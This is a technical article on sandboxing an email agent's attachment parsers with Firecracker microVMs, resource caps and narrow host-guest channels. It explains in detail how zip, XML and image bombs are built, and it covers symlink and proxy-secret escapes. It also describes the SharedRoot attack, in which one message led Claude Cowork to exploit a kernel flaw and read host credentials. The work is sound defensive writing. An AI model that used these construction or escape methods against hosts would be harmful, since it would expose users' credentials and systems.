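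This program is the main remaining contact between the attacker and the host. A hijacked guest kernel can send it requests containing any data, so the program must also parse hostile input. But a request for a disk block is far simpler than a Word file, and a few devices give the attacker much less to attack than the hundreds of system calls in a shared kernel.

A virtual machine also avoids the trade-off between security and features that a container imposes, as *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) points out. Blocking a risky system call in a container may break a program that needs it, a problem Docker's engineers had when they tried to block Copy Fail. A guest can keep every kernel feature on, because a flaw in one of them gives the attacker control of only the guest.

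A hypervisor can still be large. QEMU, a popular program for emulating devices, had more than 1.4 million lines of code in 2020 and could emulate over 40 devices, including sound and video hardware. A PDF parser needs almost none of these devices, and each one adds code that an attacker might exploit.

### Firecracker

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, wrote Firecracker to run small programs for thousands of customers on the same servers. Firecracker runs microVMs, which are virtual machines with very few devices, and replaces QEMU with about 50,000 lines of Rust. In 2020, each guest had a disk, a network connection, a serial port and a partial keyboard controller. The disk code was about 1,400 lines. Firecracker gives the guest raw disk blocks instead of a shared folder, because sharing a folder would expose the host's large and complex file system code. It still relies on KVM, which had another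 120,000 lines.

Each guest has its own Firecracker process on the host, which also runs the guest's devices. *Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM* notes that guests do not share these devices. An attacker who exploits a device therefore gains control of a process that serves only the guest they already control. Before the guest starts, a companion program called the jailer removes the process's privileges, confines it to a nearly empty folder and applies a filter that allows only 24 system calls and 30 device-control requests. These tools also isolate Linux containers, but they work better here because Firecracker needs so little from the kernel.

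Firecracker's small size also lets guests start quickly and with little extra memory. Virtual machines typically took seconds to start in 2020, but Agache and colleagues reported that Firecracker could start running an application in less than 125 milliseconds and create up to 150 guests per second on one host. Using the standard Ubuntu kernel in the guest added 900 milliseconds, partly because it waited for old devices that Firecracker doesn't have. Firecracker used about 3 megabytes per guest on top of the guest's own memory, compared with 131 for QEMU.

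These figures are six years old, but companies still quote them. Browserbase, which sells browsers for AI agents, gives the same start-up time and creation rate, and adds that programs run about 2 to 8 percent slower than directly on the hardware. In June 2026 AWS began offering Firecracker guests as a service called Lambda MicroVMs. According to *Run isolated sandboxes with full lifecycle control* (AWS, 2026), these start from a saved copy of a running guest, which makes launches "near-instant", though AWS gives no figure. A guest can have up to 32 gigabytes of memory and run for eight hours, far more than opening an invoice requires.

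Other cloud companies sell different kinds of isolation for the same purpose. InfoQ (2026) reports that Microsoft's Azure uses virtual machines, Google's agent sandbox uses gVisor, and Cloudflare's uses containers. An owner who rents a "sandbox" should check which kind of isolation it uses.

### One guest for one attachment

A disposable guest handles a single job. The agent's owner has prepared a disk image with a minimal Linux system, a ZIP reader, a PDF library and a text-recognition engine. When the zipped invoice from the new supplier arrives, a small program on the host starts a guest from this image. The image is read-only, and the guest's changes go into a temporary layer that is deleted with the guest. The same clean software therefore opens every attachment, and nothing remains from the previous file.

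The guest has no network device, so a hijacked parser can't send data out, connect to a company database or request credentials from the metadata service. A document that links to a remote template can't load it either. Leaving out the network device is simpler than using a firewall, whose rules could be misconfigured.

The owner also keeps all secrets out of the guest, including keys in the image and passwords in environment variables, so an attacker who takes over the parser finds only public software and the invoice they sent. In a cloud service, the owner also has to check for credentials that the provider supplies. The example command in AWS's announcement starts the guest with a role in the customer's account. A guest that only parses files should have a role with as few rights as possible.

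The host then gives the guest one file, for example on a small read-only disk, and waits a limited time for the text. Once the text arrives or the time runs out, the host destroys the guest by killing the Firecracker process, which requires nothing from the guest. Barracuda's customers had to replace their mail gateways after attackers got in, whereas the owner of disposable guests replaces the machine after every file, even if nothing seemed wrong.

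Destroying the guest also destroys the evidence of an attack. The host should keep the original file, the text the guest returned and a record of any crash, so that someone can investigate later by opening the file again in a new guest.

A parser can run in a virtual machine without being disposable. AWS's older Lambda service, which runs customers' functions in Firecracker guests, reuses a guest for later calls to the same function. Agache and colleagues demonstrate this with a function that adds one to a counter and returns a higher number on each call, because both the guest and the process inside it survive. Guests could last up to 12 hours. If an agent's owner put a PDF parser in such a function, an attacker who hijacked it with a malicious invoice in the morning could read other suppliers' invoices all day and change the bank details in the extracted text.

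The newer service lets customers decide when to terminate a guest. In AWS's example, the guest is suspended after 15 idle minutes and resumes with its memory intact when the next request arrives. That suits someone returning to a coding session after a break, but for attachments, the customer should terminate the guest after each job.

### Snapshots and repeated random numbers

The saved copy that AWS starts from, called a snapshot, contains the guest's memory, disk and processor registers. A restored guest therefore continues from the moment of the copy, with its programs already loaded. This can save several seconds for a large program such as LibreOffice.

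However, all guests restored from one snapshot are identical at first, as the AWS engineer Brooker (2022) explains. Computers calculate most random numbers from a secret state in memory. Two guests that start with the same state can produce the same numbers, so two web servers might choose the same encryption key or give two customers the same record number.

Loading the parser at random memory addresses makes its memory errors harder to exploit. But if the parser was already running when the owner took the snapshot, every guest restored from that snapshot has it at the same addresses. An attacker who learns an address through one attachment could then use it in the next, even though the host destroyed the first guest.

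The hypervisor can solve part of this problem by notifying the guest that it is a copy. UAPI Group's *UAPI.14 VMGenID* specifies a random 128-bit number that the hypervisor changes whenever it clones a guest or restores it to an earlier state. Firecracker supports this, and recent Linux kernels mix the new number into their random number generator.

That doesn't help programs that keep their own random number generator in memory. AWS's *Working with snapshots* therefore tells customers to create unique values only after a guest has started, and provides a modified version of the encryption library OpenSSL. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021) adds that a snapshot can preserve secrets that were in memory, so the owner should take the snapshot before any key or email enters the guest.

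A new random number also doesn't change the memory addresses of a parser that is already loaded. The owner can take the snapshot before the parser starts, then launch the parser as a new program in each restored guest once the kernel has its new number. The parser then gets new addresses, but the guest kernel's addresses still repeat, and LibreOffice again takes its usual time to start. For most mail agents, it is simpler to skip snapshots and boot each guest normally, which takes roughly a tenth of a second.

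### One guest per file, message or sender

The owner also has to decide how many files may share a guest. A hijacked parser can read every other file in its guest and return false text for them, so the decision depends on whether different people wrote the files.

Using one guest per sender is the weakest choice. The guest has to keep running between messages, so code from a malicious file can stay there and tamper with later ones. A sender's address also doesn't prove who wrote the file. Attackers sometimes forge addresses, or break into a supplier's real mailbox and reply to an existing conversation. If the supplier's accountant then sends a genuine invoice, the attacker's code in the guest could change the account number on it.

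Using one guest per message avoids this and usually gives an attacker no extra advantage, since the same person chose all the attachments. Forwarded messages are an exception. For example, an employee might collect invoices from three suppliers and send them to the agent together, and a malicious invoice could then alter the other two.

One guest per file is the safest default, and at a tenth of a second each, the extra guests add little delay. Some files have to stay together, such as the parts of a split archive or a spreadsheet that takes its figures from another. The agent can put these in one guest and open everything else separately. A ZIP archive can normally count as one file, because whoever built it could have tampered with its contents anyway. However, an archive of several suppliers' invoices has the same problem as the forwarded message.

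The message itself also needs parsing before the agent can separate its attachments. If the mail provider doesn't do this, the owner can parse the raw message in one guest and open each attachment in another. Any file written to the wrong folder through the flaw in Unstructured's handling of Outlook messages would then have disappeared with the rest of the guest.

### Disposables in Qubes OS

People were opening attachments in disposable virtual machines long before they had AI agents. Qubes OS, a desktop operating system for security-conscious users, keeps activities such as work and banking in separate virtual machines, and it has offered disposable ones for more than a decade. A user who receives a suspicious document can open it in a new disposable virtual machine, which Qubes destroys when the user closes the viewer. If the user edits the document, Qubes copies the new version back.

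Qubes runs full desktop programs, so a disposable virtual machine usually takes a few seconds to appear, and impatient users may open a file without one. An agent's owner can avoid this weakness by writing the mail-handling code so that it can open attachments only in a disposable virtual machine.

### When the whole agent is in the guest

Many sandboxes for agents put the entire agent in a virtual machine, along with its parsers and credentials. This protects the host, because an attacker who hijacks the PDF library can't read the owner's other files or install anything that outlasts the virtual machine. But the attacker can still copy the agent's mailbox token and cloud key, as they could on a shared host, and both keep working after the host destroys the virtual machine.

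AWS makes the same point in its marketing for Lambda MicroVMs and suggests a separate guest for each task. Two sandboxes from October 2026 instead keep the agent in the guest and move some of its secrets outside it.

*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) describes a microVM for people who run Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on a Mac. A small program outside the microVM adds the user's Claude login to the agent's requests, so the login normally stays out of the microVM. SideKernel doesn't yet do this for other secrets, such as a mailbox token.

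Prasakis chose convenience over strict isolation in several places. SideKernel shares the user's current folder with the guest, so an agent running there can change or delete anything in the folder. The network is on unless the user turns it off. A "save" command carries installed software over to later guests. If an attacker controls the guest when the user saves, malicious changes may carry over too.

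These choices came from a survey of 68 people who used coding agents. Of these, 26 currently ran the agents in some kind of sandbox and 35 never had. A third of the respondents worked in security, so Prasakis expects the real share of sandbox users to be lower. Among the 33 who had tried a sandbox, eight complained about setting up their tools again, eight about networking, and only four about slowness. A guest that only parses files avoids the two most common complaints because it needs no personal settings and no network.

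SideKernel passed 19 of 23 tests, as many as Docker's competing product, while three other sandboxes passed 12. But the tests covered convenience features, such as pasting an image into the guest, and Prasakis both designed and ran them. Prasakis gives no figures for speed or memory, and SideKernel has not had a formal security review.

*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a stricter system that runs each agent job in a Firecracker guest without a network card. Programs in the guest can reach the internet only through a proxy on the host. The guest holds a placeholder for each secret, and the proxy replaces it with the real value only in requests to the site the secret is for. The proxy always refuses to connect to the metadata service. When the job ends, changes to the agent's working files come back as a list of edits, and everything else in the guest is discarded. A separate program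 then approves or rejects the edits file by file.

Ghosh tested the system on real virtualization hardware. It passed all 13 checks, including one that looked for a network card and one that tried to send a secret in the wrong part of a request. The checks took 28.5 seconds, including the time to download an image and boot, but much of that was deliberate waiting, so it is a poor measure of how fast a guest starts. The checks were scripted, and nobody has yet reported putting a capable agent in the guest and telling it to escape. The first version doesn't use Firecracker's jailer, which Ghosh calls the most important missing protection.

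The proxy also has to parse requests from a guest that may be hostile. Ghosh's fuzzing found nine flaws in the system, all now fixed. The worst let a program in the guest write a request so that the proxy added a real secret and forwarded the request with another site's address. A server that relied on that address could have passed the secret to the attacker.

Even a perfect proxy can only stop an attacker from stealing a token, not from using it. If a mail agent runs in such a guest with a placeholder for its mailbox token, a hijacked PDF library can send requests to the mail service, and the proxy will add the token to each one. The attacker could search the mailbox for password-reset links and email them out. Tracekit Box stops a guest after an hour by default, which limits the damage but leaves plenty of time for this attack. Ghosh acknowledges that the system controls which sites an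 agent can contact but not what it sends them.

A mail agent is therefore safer if its parser runs in its own guest, with no network access and no placeholder. The agent can run in a second guest behind a proxy, or on an ordinary machine, and receive only the extracted text. If the agent writes its own scripts to open files, as coding agents do, those scripts must also run in the parser's guest. The extracted text can still contain a prompt injection, so the proxy and limits on the agent's actions remain useful.

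### Delay, memory and nested virtualization

As with gVisor, the start-up delay matters little for email. An owner who wants to avoid it can keep a few empty guests ready, as AWS does. The average number needed is the rate at which files arrive multiplied by the time it takes to create a guest. If creating a guest takes 125 milliseconds, one spare guest is enough for an average of eight files per second. An agent that handles a thousand attachments a day receives only one about every minute and a half.

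Each virtual machine needs more memory than the 3 megabytes that Firecracker itself uses, because the guest also needs room for its kernel and parser. A PDF library may need only a few hundred megabytes, but an office suite needs more, and Tracekit Box gives each guest 2 gigabytes by default. Firecracker assigns real memory only as the guest uses it. AWS has promised guests up to ten times the resources their server had, without problems, though a company that opens a few files at a time doesn't need to overcommit that much.

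Running a hypervisor on a rented cloud server used to be harder. Such a server is usually a virtual machine itself, and a hypervisor inside it works properly only if the provider passes through the processor's virtualization features, an arrangement called nested virtualization. *I tried nested virtualization which is now available* (Akaike, 2026) reports that AWS first offered this on ordinary servers on 12 February 2026. Before that, AWS customers had to rent a whole physical machine, and even the smallest was expensive.

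AWS's *Use nested virtualization to run hypervisors in Amazon EC2 instances* now lists more than a dozen server types that support nested virtualization at no extra charge. AWS recommends physical machines for work that is sensitive to delays, but parsing attachments can tolerate them. AWS also makes the customer responsible for securing the inner hypervisor. An attacker who escapes from the inner guest reaches the customer's rented server, so the mailbox token should be on a different server.

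### Keeping the guest up to date

Maintenance is the most lasting burden. The guest is a second operating system, and the owner has to rebuild its image whenever a parser gets a fix. They also have to replace any snapshots, because restoring an old one brings back the old parser. A script can rebuild both every night and test them on a few ordinary invoices before the agent uses them.

The hypervisor needs updates as well. In January 2026, AWS disclosed a flaw in the jailer that could let someone overwrite files on the host (AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026)). In April, AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) described a memory error that let root in a guest crash Firecracker and possibly run code on the host. The error was in Firecracker's support for PCI, a standard way of connecting devices. In 2020, Agache and colleagues had listed PCI among the features Firecracker lacked, so the flaw was in code added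 later. A parser guest should have as few newer features turned on as possible.

An owner who doesn't want to follow such notices can rent guests from a provider that updates the hypervisor, but still has to update the parsers in the image. Either way, a disposable guest makes a late parser update less dangerous. An attacker who exploits an old PDF library on a shared host can take the mailbox token immediately, while an attacker in a disposable guest must also exploit a flaw in the hypervisor before the host destroys the guest.

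## Zip bombs and the limits on CPU, memory, disk and time

A crafted file can also disable an agent without taking over a parser, by making the parser use up the machine's memory, disk space or processor time. The best-known example is the zip bomb. A disposable guest doesn't solve this by itself, because it shares hardware with everything else on the host. The owner also has to set limits that the host enforces from outside the guest.

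### How far a ZIP file can expand

Most ZIP files are compressed with DEFLATE, which replaces repeated data with short instructions to copy earlier bytes. Each instruction takes at least two bits and produces at most 258 bytes. One byte can therefore hold four instructions, which produce up to 4 × 258 = 1,032 bytes. The developers of zlib, a widely used DEFLATE library, give this 1,032-to-1 ratio as the theoretical limit. They came close to it by compressing 50 MB of zeros to about 49 KB.

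Many mail services accept attachments of up to 25 MB. At a compression ratio of 1,032 to 1, a file of that size expands to about 26 GB, which is more than the free space on many small servers. If the service applies its limit after base64 encoding, the largest file it accepts expands to about 19 GB.

Attackers can get past the limit by putting archives inside archives. *I Came to Drop Bombs* (Marie, 2016) describes the most famous example, 42.zip. The file is 42,374 bytes long and contains 16 archives, each of which contains 16 more, and so on for five levels. The 1,048,576 (16⁵) archives at the bottom each hold one 4.3 GB file, for a total of 4.5 petabytes (4.5 million gigabytes).

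A program that unpacks only the outer layer gets 16 small archives totalling 0.6 MB, and most ZIP readers stop there. An agent looking for an invoice may reasonably go on to open an archive it finds inside the first. A script that continues until no archives are left would try to unpack all 4.5 petabytes.

*In the Compression Hornet's Nest*, by Pellegrino, Balzarotti and colleagues, traces zip bombs to 1996, when someone uploaded one to an online bulletin board and waited for the administrator to unpack it. By 2001 attackers were emailing them to disable antivirus software.

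### Many files from one compressed block

*A better zip bomb* (Fifield, 2019) describes a way to exceed the limit without nesting. A ZIP archive ends with a list of entries, each giving a file's name and its location in the archive. Most ZIP readers don't check whether two entries use the same data. In Fifield's archive, every entry uses the same block of highly compressed data, so the reader decompresses that block and writes a new file for each entry.

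Each entry adds some overhead, h. Without the file name, this is 81 bytes: 46 in the list, 30 for a second header next to the data, and 5 that make the reader treat the following header as ordinary content. An archive of S bytes with N entries therefore has S − hN bytes left for the shared block, and its output is roughly

1032 × N × (S − hN)

Adding entries produces more copies of the block but leaves less room for it. The output is largest when the overhead takes up half the archive, so that N = S/(2h). It is then

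1032 × S² / (4h)

For an archive the size of 42.zip, with S = 42,374 and h = 81, the formula gives 5.7 GB. The archive Fifield built at this size has 250 entries and unpacks to 5.46 GB. Most of the difference comes from file names, which each appear twice and raise h to about 85. With that value, the formula gives 5.45 GB.

The output grows with the square of S, so an archive twice as large produces four times as much data. This holds up to about 8.3 MB, where the ZIP format's limits on file size and number of entries start to apply. Fifield's archive of just under 10 MB unpacks to 281 terabytes, close to the original format's maximum. The Zip64 extension removes those limits, and by the same formula a 25 MB attachment that used it could expand to more than a petabyte.

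A server with 20 GB of free disk space fills up whether an attachment expands to 26 GB or 281 terabytes, so the largest expansion sizes matter less than they seem to. Writing 281 terabytes at 500 MB per second would also take more than six days. The 42 kB archive is more of a problem for a mail agent because it will pass any sensible limit on attachment size.

### Bombs in XML, images and PDFs

XML entities, the shorthands behind the Tika flaw, make another kind of bomb possible. A document can define one shorthand as a short word, a second as ten copies of the first, a third as ten copies of the second, and so on. After nine steps of copying, one shorthand stands for a billion copies of the word, which is why people call the attack "billion laughs". If the word has three letters, less than a kilobyte of XML turns into 3 GB of text. According to Pellegrino and colleagues, the attack appeared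 in 2003 as a flaw in the library libxml2, and the same weakness turned up in Apache's web server in 2009 and in several chat servers in 2011.

Turning off external entities doesn't prevent this, because the document doesn't refer to anything outside itself. The XML reader has to limit the expansion or refuse documents that define entities. Refusing them causes few problems, since ordinary Word and Excel files don't define any.

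Images can be bombs because a decoder usually reserves memory for every pixel, however well the picture compresses. Marie made a single-colour picture of 10,000 by 10,000 pixels that took up 316 KB as a PNG and 552 bytes as a JPEG 2000, but about 95 MB once decoded. A program that stores four bytes per pixel would need 400 MB for it. Programs can check the dimensions before decoding, but when Marie wrote, libpng, the standard PNG library, allowed up to a million pixels each way by default. An image of that size would need at least a terabyte.

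PDFs also use DEFLATE, and a PDF can apply it several times to the same data. Fifield mentions a 2.6 kB PDF by the researcher Didier Stevens that contained a gigabyte, so an agent that refuses ZIP attachments can still receive a bomb. Office suites are also exposed. When someone renamed Fifield's 10 MB archive as a Word document, LibreOffice repeatedly created and deleted a temporary file of about 4 GB while it tried to identify the format, though it eventually finished.

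Other files waste processor time without producing much output. *SlowFuzz* (2017) presents a tool that searches for such files automatically. Its files made the decompression program bzip2 run about 300 times slower, although each still took only a fifth of a second. *ATLANTIS* (2025) describes an AI-driven system for finding flaws and reports a crafted ZIP file that made the Java library Apache Commons Compress loop until it crashed, because two entries in a table pointed to each other. A limit on unpacked size would not have caught any of these files.

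### ClamAV and the overlapping files

Böck reported in *clamav* (August 2019) that Fifield's archives made the virus scanner ClamAV use extreme amounts of processor time. Mail servers often run ClamAV as a daemon, a background program that scans files for other programs. Interrupting a scan did not stop the daemon from processing the bomb, and administrators couldn't shut the daemon down in the normal way. Böck warned that an attacker could make a mail server unusable by emailing it such a file.

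ClamAV (2019) released a first fix on 5 August, which looked for overlapping entries. It compared only adjacent entries, and Fifield quickly found a variation that got past it. On 21 August ClamAV added a limit on scanning time, two minutes by default, which works even if the scanner doesn't recognise the zip bomb.

However, a scan that reached the time limit could report a bomb as clean. In October, the Debian Linux bug report *clamav* (Lefeuvre, 2019) described two scans of the 42 kB bomb with the corrected version. The first ended after two minutes with the result "OK". The second identified the bomb after 52 seconds. A mail system that relied on the first result would have delivered the file. An agent's owner should therefore make sure that the software treats a timeout as a failed scan.

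### Checks inside the parser

Developers usually respond to zip bombs by adding checks to the program that unpacks the file. Each check misses some bombs, and most also reject some harmless files.

A ratio check stops the unpacking when the output exceeds, for example, 100 times the size of the input. A harmless spreadsheet full of zeros can exceed that limit. An attacker can also add random data to stay below it, and a 25 MB archive that expands at 90 to 1 still produces 2.25 GB.

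A limit on nesting depth stops 42.zip but not Fifield's archives, which have only one layer. A limit on the number of entries would have to be below 250 to catch the 42 kB version, and a legitimate archive of a year's receipts can easily have more entries than that.

Overlap detection catches Fifield's construction but not ordinary zip bombs. When Debian added it to UnZip, the program could no longer open some Java packages and one of Firefox's own files. Python's ZIP reader got the check only nearly five years after Fifield's paper, according to *Quoted zip-bomb protection for zipfile* (Durbin, 2024).

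Some programs add up the unpacked sizes stated in an archive before unpacking it. The attacker controls those numbers, so this check is reliable only if the program also stops unpacking at the stated size. Pellegrino and colleagues found the check recommended in a guide to secure Java programming and contacted the publishers, who corrected the guide.

Counting bytes takes less computation and is more reliable than asking a language model, even a large one, whether a file looks dangerous. In *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026) argue against leaving such decisions to a model. In their tests of coding agents, a small model acting as judge blocked every attack but also 98.3 percent of the harmless actions. A larger model would probably do better.

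The best internal check is to decompress the file a piece at a time, count the real output and stop at a threshold. Pellegrino and colleagues consider this correct if implemented properly. But every parser that decompresses data needs this check, and library authors often leave it to the programmers who use the library. FiloSottile (2019), in *archive/zip*, asked for such limits in the standard library of the Go programming language. When one part of a program reaches its limit, it also has to signal the other parts to stop. In Apache's web server, the PHP module stopped accepting data at its limit, but the decompressor in front of it kept decompressing.

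Counting the output doesn't help with a file that loops or an image that needs too much memory. An attacker who has hijacked the parser can also skip the count.

Fifield concludes that developers "should impose external limits on time and other resources" rather than try to block each known attack. Fifield tested this approach on a copy of the server software behind Mozilla's site for browser add-ons. The bomb expanded as fast as the disk allowed until it reached the time limit. The server then killed the process and later removed the files. Internal checks are still a useful first step, because they can reject an obvious bomb in milliseconds and free the guest for the next file.

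### What happens without caps

Pellegrino and colleagues sent messages of about 4 MB, most of which expanded to about 4 GB, to 19 network programs and extensions. Only four handled compression safely. One message made the chat server Prosody use 7.7 GB of a machine's 8 GB of memory before the operating system killed the server. When 24 attackers sent messages to Apache's web server at once, its response time rose from 1 second to 142 seconds. Under the same load, the program Apache CXF wrote 93 GB to disk because it unpacked each invalid message in full to save the first 100 KB in a log.

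On a shared host, a parser that uses up memory or disk space can also disrupt other programs. When Linux runs out of memory, the kernel kills a process, which may be the agent or a database instead of the parser. If the disk is full, the mail server can't store new messages and the database can't record payments. Fifield passes on a report that a zip bomb could fill the storage of iPhones running iOS 12 or 13, even if the user only previewed it. Apps malfunctioned, and some phones needed a factory reset.

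### Five caps for a guest

Suppose an owner sets these caps for each guest that opens invoices:

| Cap | Setting | When the guest reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | 1 virtual CPU | The parser runs more slowly but doesn't stop |
| Memory | 1 GB | The guest's kernel kills the parser, or the guest crashes |
| Disk | 2 GB | Further writes fail, and the parser stops with an error |
| Output | 5 MB | The host stops reading and discards the result |
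| Time | 30 seconds | The host kills the guest |

When the 42 kB bomb arrives, the ZIP reader starts writing 250 files of about 22 MB each. The disk fills during the 92nd file, probably within a few seconds, and the reader reports an error. The host destroys the guest, and the other guests continue as before.

A guest with one virtual CPU can use only about one processor core, however many programs an attacker starts inside it. The host can lower this limit, for example to half a core, with cgroups, the Linux feature that limits groups of processes. The cgroup should contain the whole hypervisor process, because emulating a disk also takes processor time. This cap protects other virtual machines on the host but never ends a job, so it has to be combined with a timer.

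Memory is the easiest resource to cap, since a guest can't use more than it was created with. The host still needs enough memory for every guest to reach its cap at once, because an attacker can send ten bombs together. If ten 1 GB guests can run at once, the host needs 10 GB for them, plus some for the hypervisor. AWS can promise guests more memory than the host has because thousands of unrelated customers rarely need it all at the same moment.

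Disk space has the same problem, because the file that serves as a guest's disk often starts small and grows as the guest writes to it. Ten guests capped at 2 GB each can fill a host that has 15 GB free without any of them exceeding its cap. The owner can reserve the space in advance or put these files on a separate partition. A guest that writes at full speed can also slow down other guests' disks, so the owner should limit each guest's disk speed, which Firecracker can do.

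The output needs a size limit because the extracted text can be a bomb too, such as 5 GB of the letter A. The host should count the bytes as it reads them and ignore any length the guest reports. If the host logs the guest's console messages, they also need a limit, or an attacker can use them to fill the host's disk.

The timer has to run on the host, because an attacker who controls the guest's kernel also controls its clock. It should measure elapsed time instead of processor time, since a program that only waits uses almost no processor time but still occupies a guest. When the time is up, the host has to kill the process doing the work. Cancelling the request isn't enough, as the ClamAV daemon's behavior showed. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an owner who uses containers can kill a whole cgroup with a single command, including processes that are just starting.

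### When bombs arrive faster than guests can open them

Limits protect the host, but an attacker can still delay other people's mail. Suppose the owner runs ten guests at once, each with a 30-second time limit. If a harmless invoice takes two seconds, the guests can normally handle 300 a minute. An attacker can reduce that to as few as 20 by sending files that run until the timer stops them. These figures leave out the start-up delay, which makes little difference.

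Now an attacker sends 30 files a minute that each keep a parser busy for the full 30 seconds. The queue grows by ten files a minute. After an hour, 600 files are waiting, and a real invoice arriving then waits half an hour. If each file is 50 kB, the attack takes only 1.5 MB of email a minute. The attacker can prepare the files in advance and reuse them, while the owner pays for processor time on every attempt.

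A quota for each sender works better than adding guests, because an attacker can fill twice as many guests by sending twice as many files. If there are ten guests and no sender may use more than two at a time, a flood from one address leaves eight for everyone else.

The quota should count files or guest time, not messages, because one message can carry a hundred attachments. Files inside an attachment must also count towards the sender's quota. Otherwise, an agent that opens every nested archive in a new guest would start more than a million guests for one copy of 42.zip. Those guests could block the queue even if each stayed within its own caps.

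An attacker with many addresses can get around a per-sender quota. The owner can therefore reserve some guests for senders the company already deals with, after checking that the mail comes from their domain. If six of the ten guests are reserved, strangers' files share the other four, which handle at least eight files a minute. A flood from new addresses then delays only mail from other strangers. That delay still harms a company that depends on job applications or new customers, but invoices from its existing suppliers arrive on time.

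### Retries

Programs that process jobs from a queue usually retry jobs that fail. This is sensible if the network was down for a moment, but a bomb fails every time. With three retries, each bomb takes up a guest four times, so ten guests that could handle 20 bombs a minute handle only five. With unlimited retries, ten bombs can occupy all ten guests indefinitely.

An agent may also retry without being told to. Zheng and colleagues recorded coding agents working on 144 programming tasks with two models. The agent ran the same test command at least three times in a row in 85 percent of the tasks with one model and 97 percent with the other, and in one case it did so 56 times in a row. Repeating a test after changing the code is often reasonable, so these figures don't mean that the agents were stuck. But an agent may well retry a PDF that timed out, perhaps with another library.

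The program that starts the guests should therefore count the attempts itself and identify each file by its fingerprint, so that a new name doesn't reset the count. It should also record why each attempt failed. If the guest never started, the fault is probably the host's, and a second attempt is reasonable. If the file reached a cap, the program should set it aside and report the failure to the agent. The agent can then ask a known supplier for a smaller file, or pass the message to a person with a warning not to open the attachment on an ordinary computer.

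### Large honest files

Some legitimate files need more memory and time than an invoice does. An A4 page scanned in colour at 300 dots per inch has 8.7 million pixels and takes up about 26 MB when decoded. A 200-page contract scanned this way needs about 26 MB if the program decodes one page at a time, but 5.2 GB if it decodes them all at once. If text recognition takes a second per page, the contract also needs more than three minutes. Limits on image size can block legitimate files too. A building plan on A0 paper, scanned at the same resolution, has about 140 million pixels, more than Marie's bomb.

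The owner can find suitable caps by running a few months of real attachments through guests with generous limits and recording the most time, memory, disk space and output that each file needed. Average use is a poor guide because it can be far below the peak. In the most extreme task that Zheng and colleagues recorded, the agent's container used 264 MB of memory on average but briefly needed 4,060 MB. They point out that a cap at the average would kill legitimate tasks, while a cap at the peak would leave over 90 percent of the memory unused most of the time. That waste matters much less for a guest that disappears after two seconds than for a coding agent that runs for several minutes, so the owner can set the guest's cap above the peak.

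Parsers should also be more predictable than coding agents. Zheng and colleagues ran one task three times, and it took 402, 222 and 259 seconds because the model chose a different solution each time. A PDF library does nearly the same work whenever it opens the same file, so a cap of two or three times the highest measurement is probably enough. An agent that writes a new script for each attachment needs a wider margin.

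Generous caps on memory and disk space do little harm as long as the host can provide the total for all guests. A generous time limit does more harm because it reduces the number of bombs the guests can process each minute. If the owner raises it from 30 seconds to five minutes to allow for long contracts, ten guests may handle only two files a minute.

Two time limits solve most of this. The owner can give every file five seconds in one of eight guests, then move unfinished files to a second queue, where two guests allow up to five minutes per file. The eight guests then handle at least 96 files a minute, even if all of them are bombs, and most invoices never wait behind a slow file. The contract's first five seconds of work are lost, and it starts again in the second queue. Bombs end up there too, and that queue may handle as few as 24 files an hour, so sender quotas matter most there.

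## What passes between the host and the guest

The processor keeps a guest out of the host's memory, but the guest still has to receive an attachment and return a result. Every other connection the owner adds, such as a shared folder or a network, gives a hijacked guest another way to affect the host. Two flaws disclosed in 2026, one in Anthropic's Claude Cowork and one in Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, let attackers get out through a connection to the host without breaking the hypervisor or the sandbox.

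### One file or a shared folder

The safest way to give a guest an attachment is to copy it onto a small read-only disk. The host can do this without parsing the file, and the disk contains nothing else for a hijacked parser to read.

A shared folder, also called a mount, is more convenient. The guest sees a folder on the host as if it were on the guest's own disk, and any changes the guest makes appear on the host immediately. This suits a person editing a project with an agent. It is a poor choice for a parser, because an attacker who takes over the guest can read all the files in the folder and, if the folder is writable, change them. A malicious invoice opened from a writable shared folder of invoices could alter all the others, even if the owner starts a new guest for each file.

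A guest can also use a writable folder to make host programs read or write the wrong files. GCVE's *CVE-2026-39861* (2026) describes a case in Claude Code. Commands in its sandbox could create a symbolic link, a folder entry that points to another location. When Claude Code's main process, which ran outside the sandbox, later wrote to a path that went through the link, it wrote the file outside the user's workspace. Neither the sandboxed commands nor the main process could have done this alone. Similarly, if a guest leaves a link called result.txt that points to the agent's key file, a host program that follows the link without checking it will read the key and pass it to the model as the text of an invoice.

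The guest cannot change files or plant links in a read-only folder, but it can still read every file there. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* advises developers who share folders to find where a link leads before checking whether the path is allowed.

### SharedRoot

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work. Until recently, it usually ran its code in a Linux virtual machine on the user's computer, and the user chose a folder for it to work in. Anthropic wrote in a May 2026 post that the virtual machine could access only this folder and a settings folder on the host.

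In July, researchers at Accomplish AI published an attack called SharedRoot. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*, Cowork's virtual machine also had a writable mount of the Mac's entire file system, which only root in the guest was meant to use. The researchers connected a folder and sent Cowork one short message. The agent used a flaw in the guest's Linux kernel, CVE-2026-46331, to become root, and could then read and write anything on the Mac that the logged-in user could, including SSH keys and cloud credentials. The Mac showed no permission prompt. Accomplish AI estimated that roughly 500,000 users were exposed.

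The kernel flaw resembles Copy Fail, and a virtual machine should confine it to the guest. In Cowork, however, the guest's own kernel enforced the rule that kept ordinary users away from the Mac's files, so the rule stopped working once the attacker controlled that kernel. Anthropic's description, which is of the first version of Cowork, may have been true for that version or for an ordinary account in the guest.

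The host could have enforced the rule by not sharing the rest of the disk. TechRadar quotes Accomplish AI recommending that Anthropic share only the connected folders, or at least make the mount read-only. The first option is much better because an attacker can still copy SSH keys from a read-only mount.

The Next Web reports that Anthropic closed the researchers' report as "informative" without a direct fix. Cowork has since changed in a way that avoids the problem for most new tasks. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile*, new tasks on the Pro, Max and Ultra plans have run on Anthropic's servers since 6 October, and users can't switch back. When a task needs a file from the user's computer, the desktop app fetches a copy of just that file, and only from a folder the user has connected. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* adds that each request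 is checked against the user's permissions before it runs. The guest therefore has to request each file from a program outside it, and becoming root in the guest doesn't change what that program allows.

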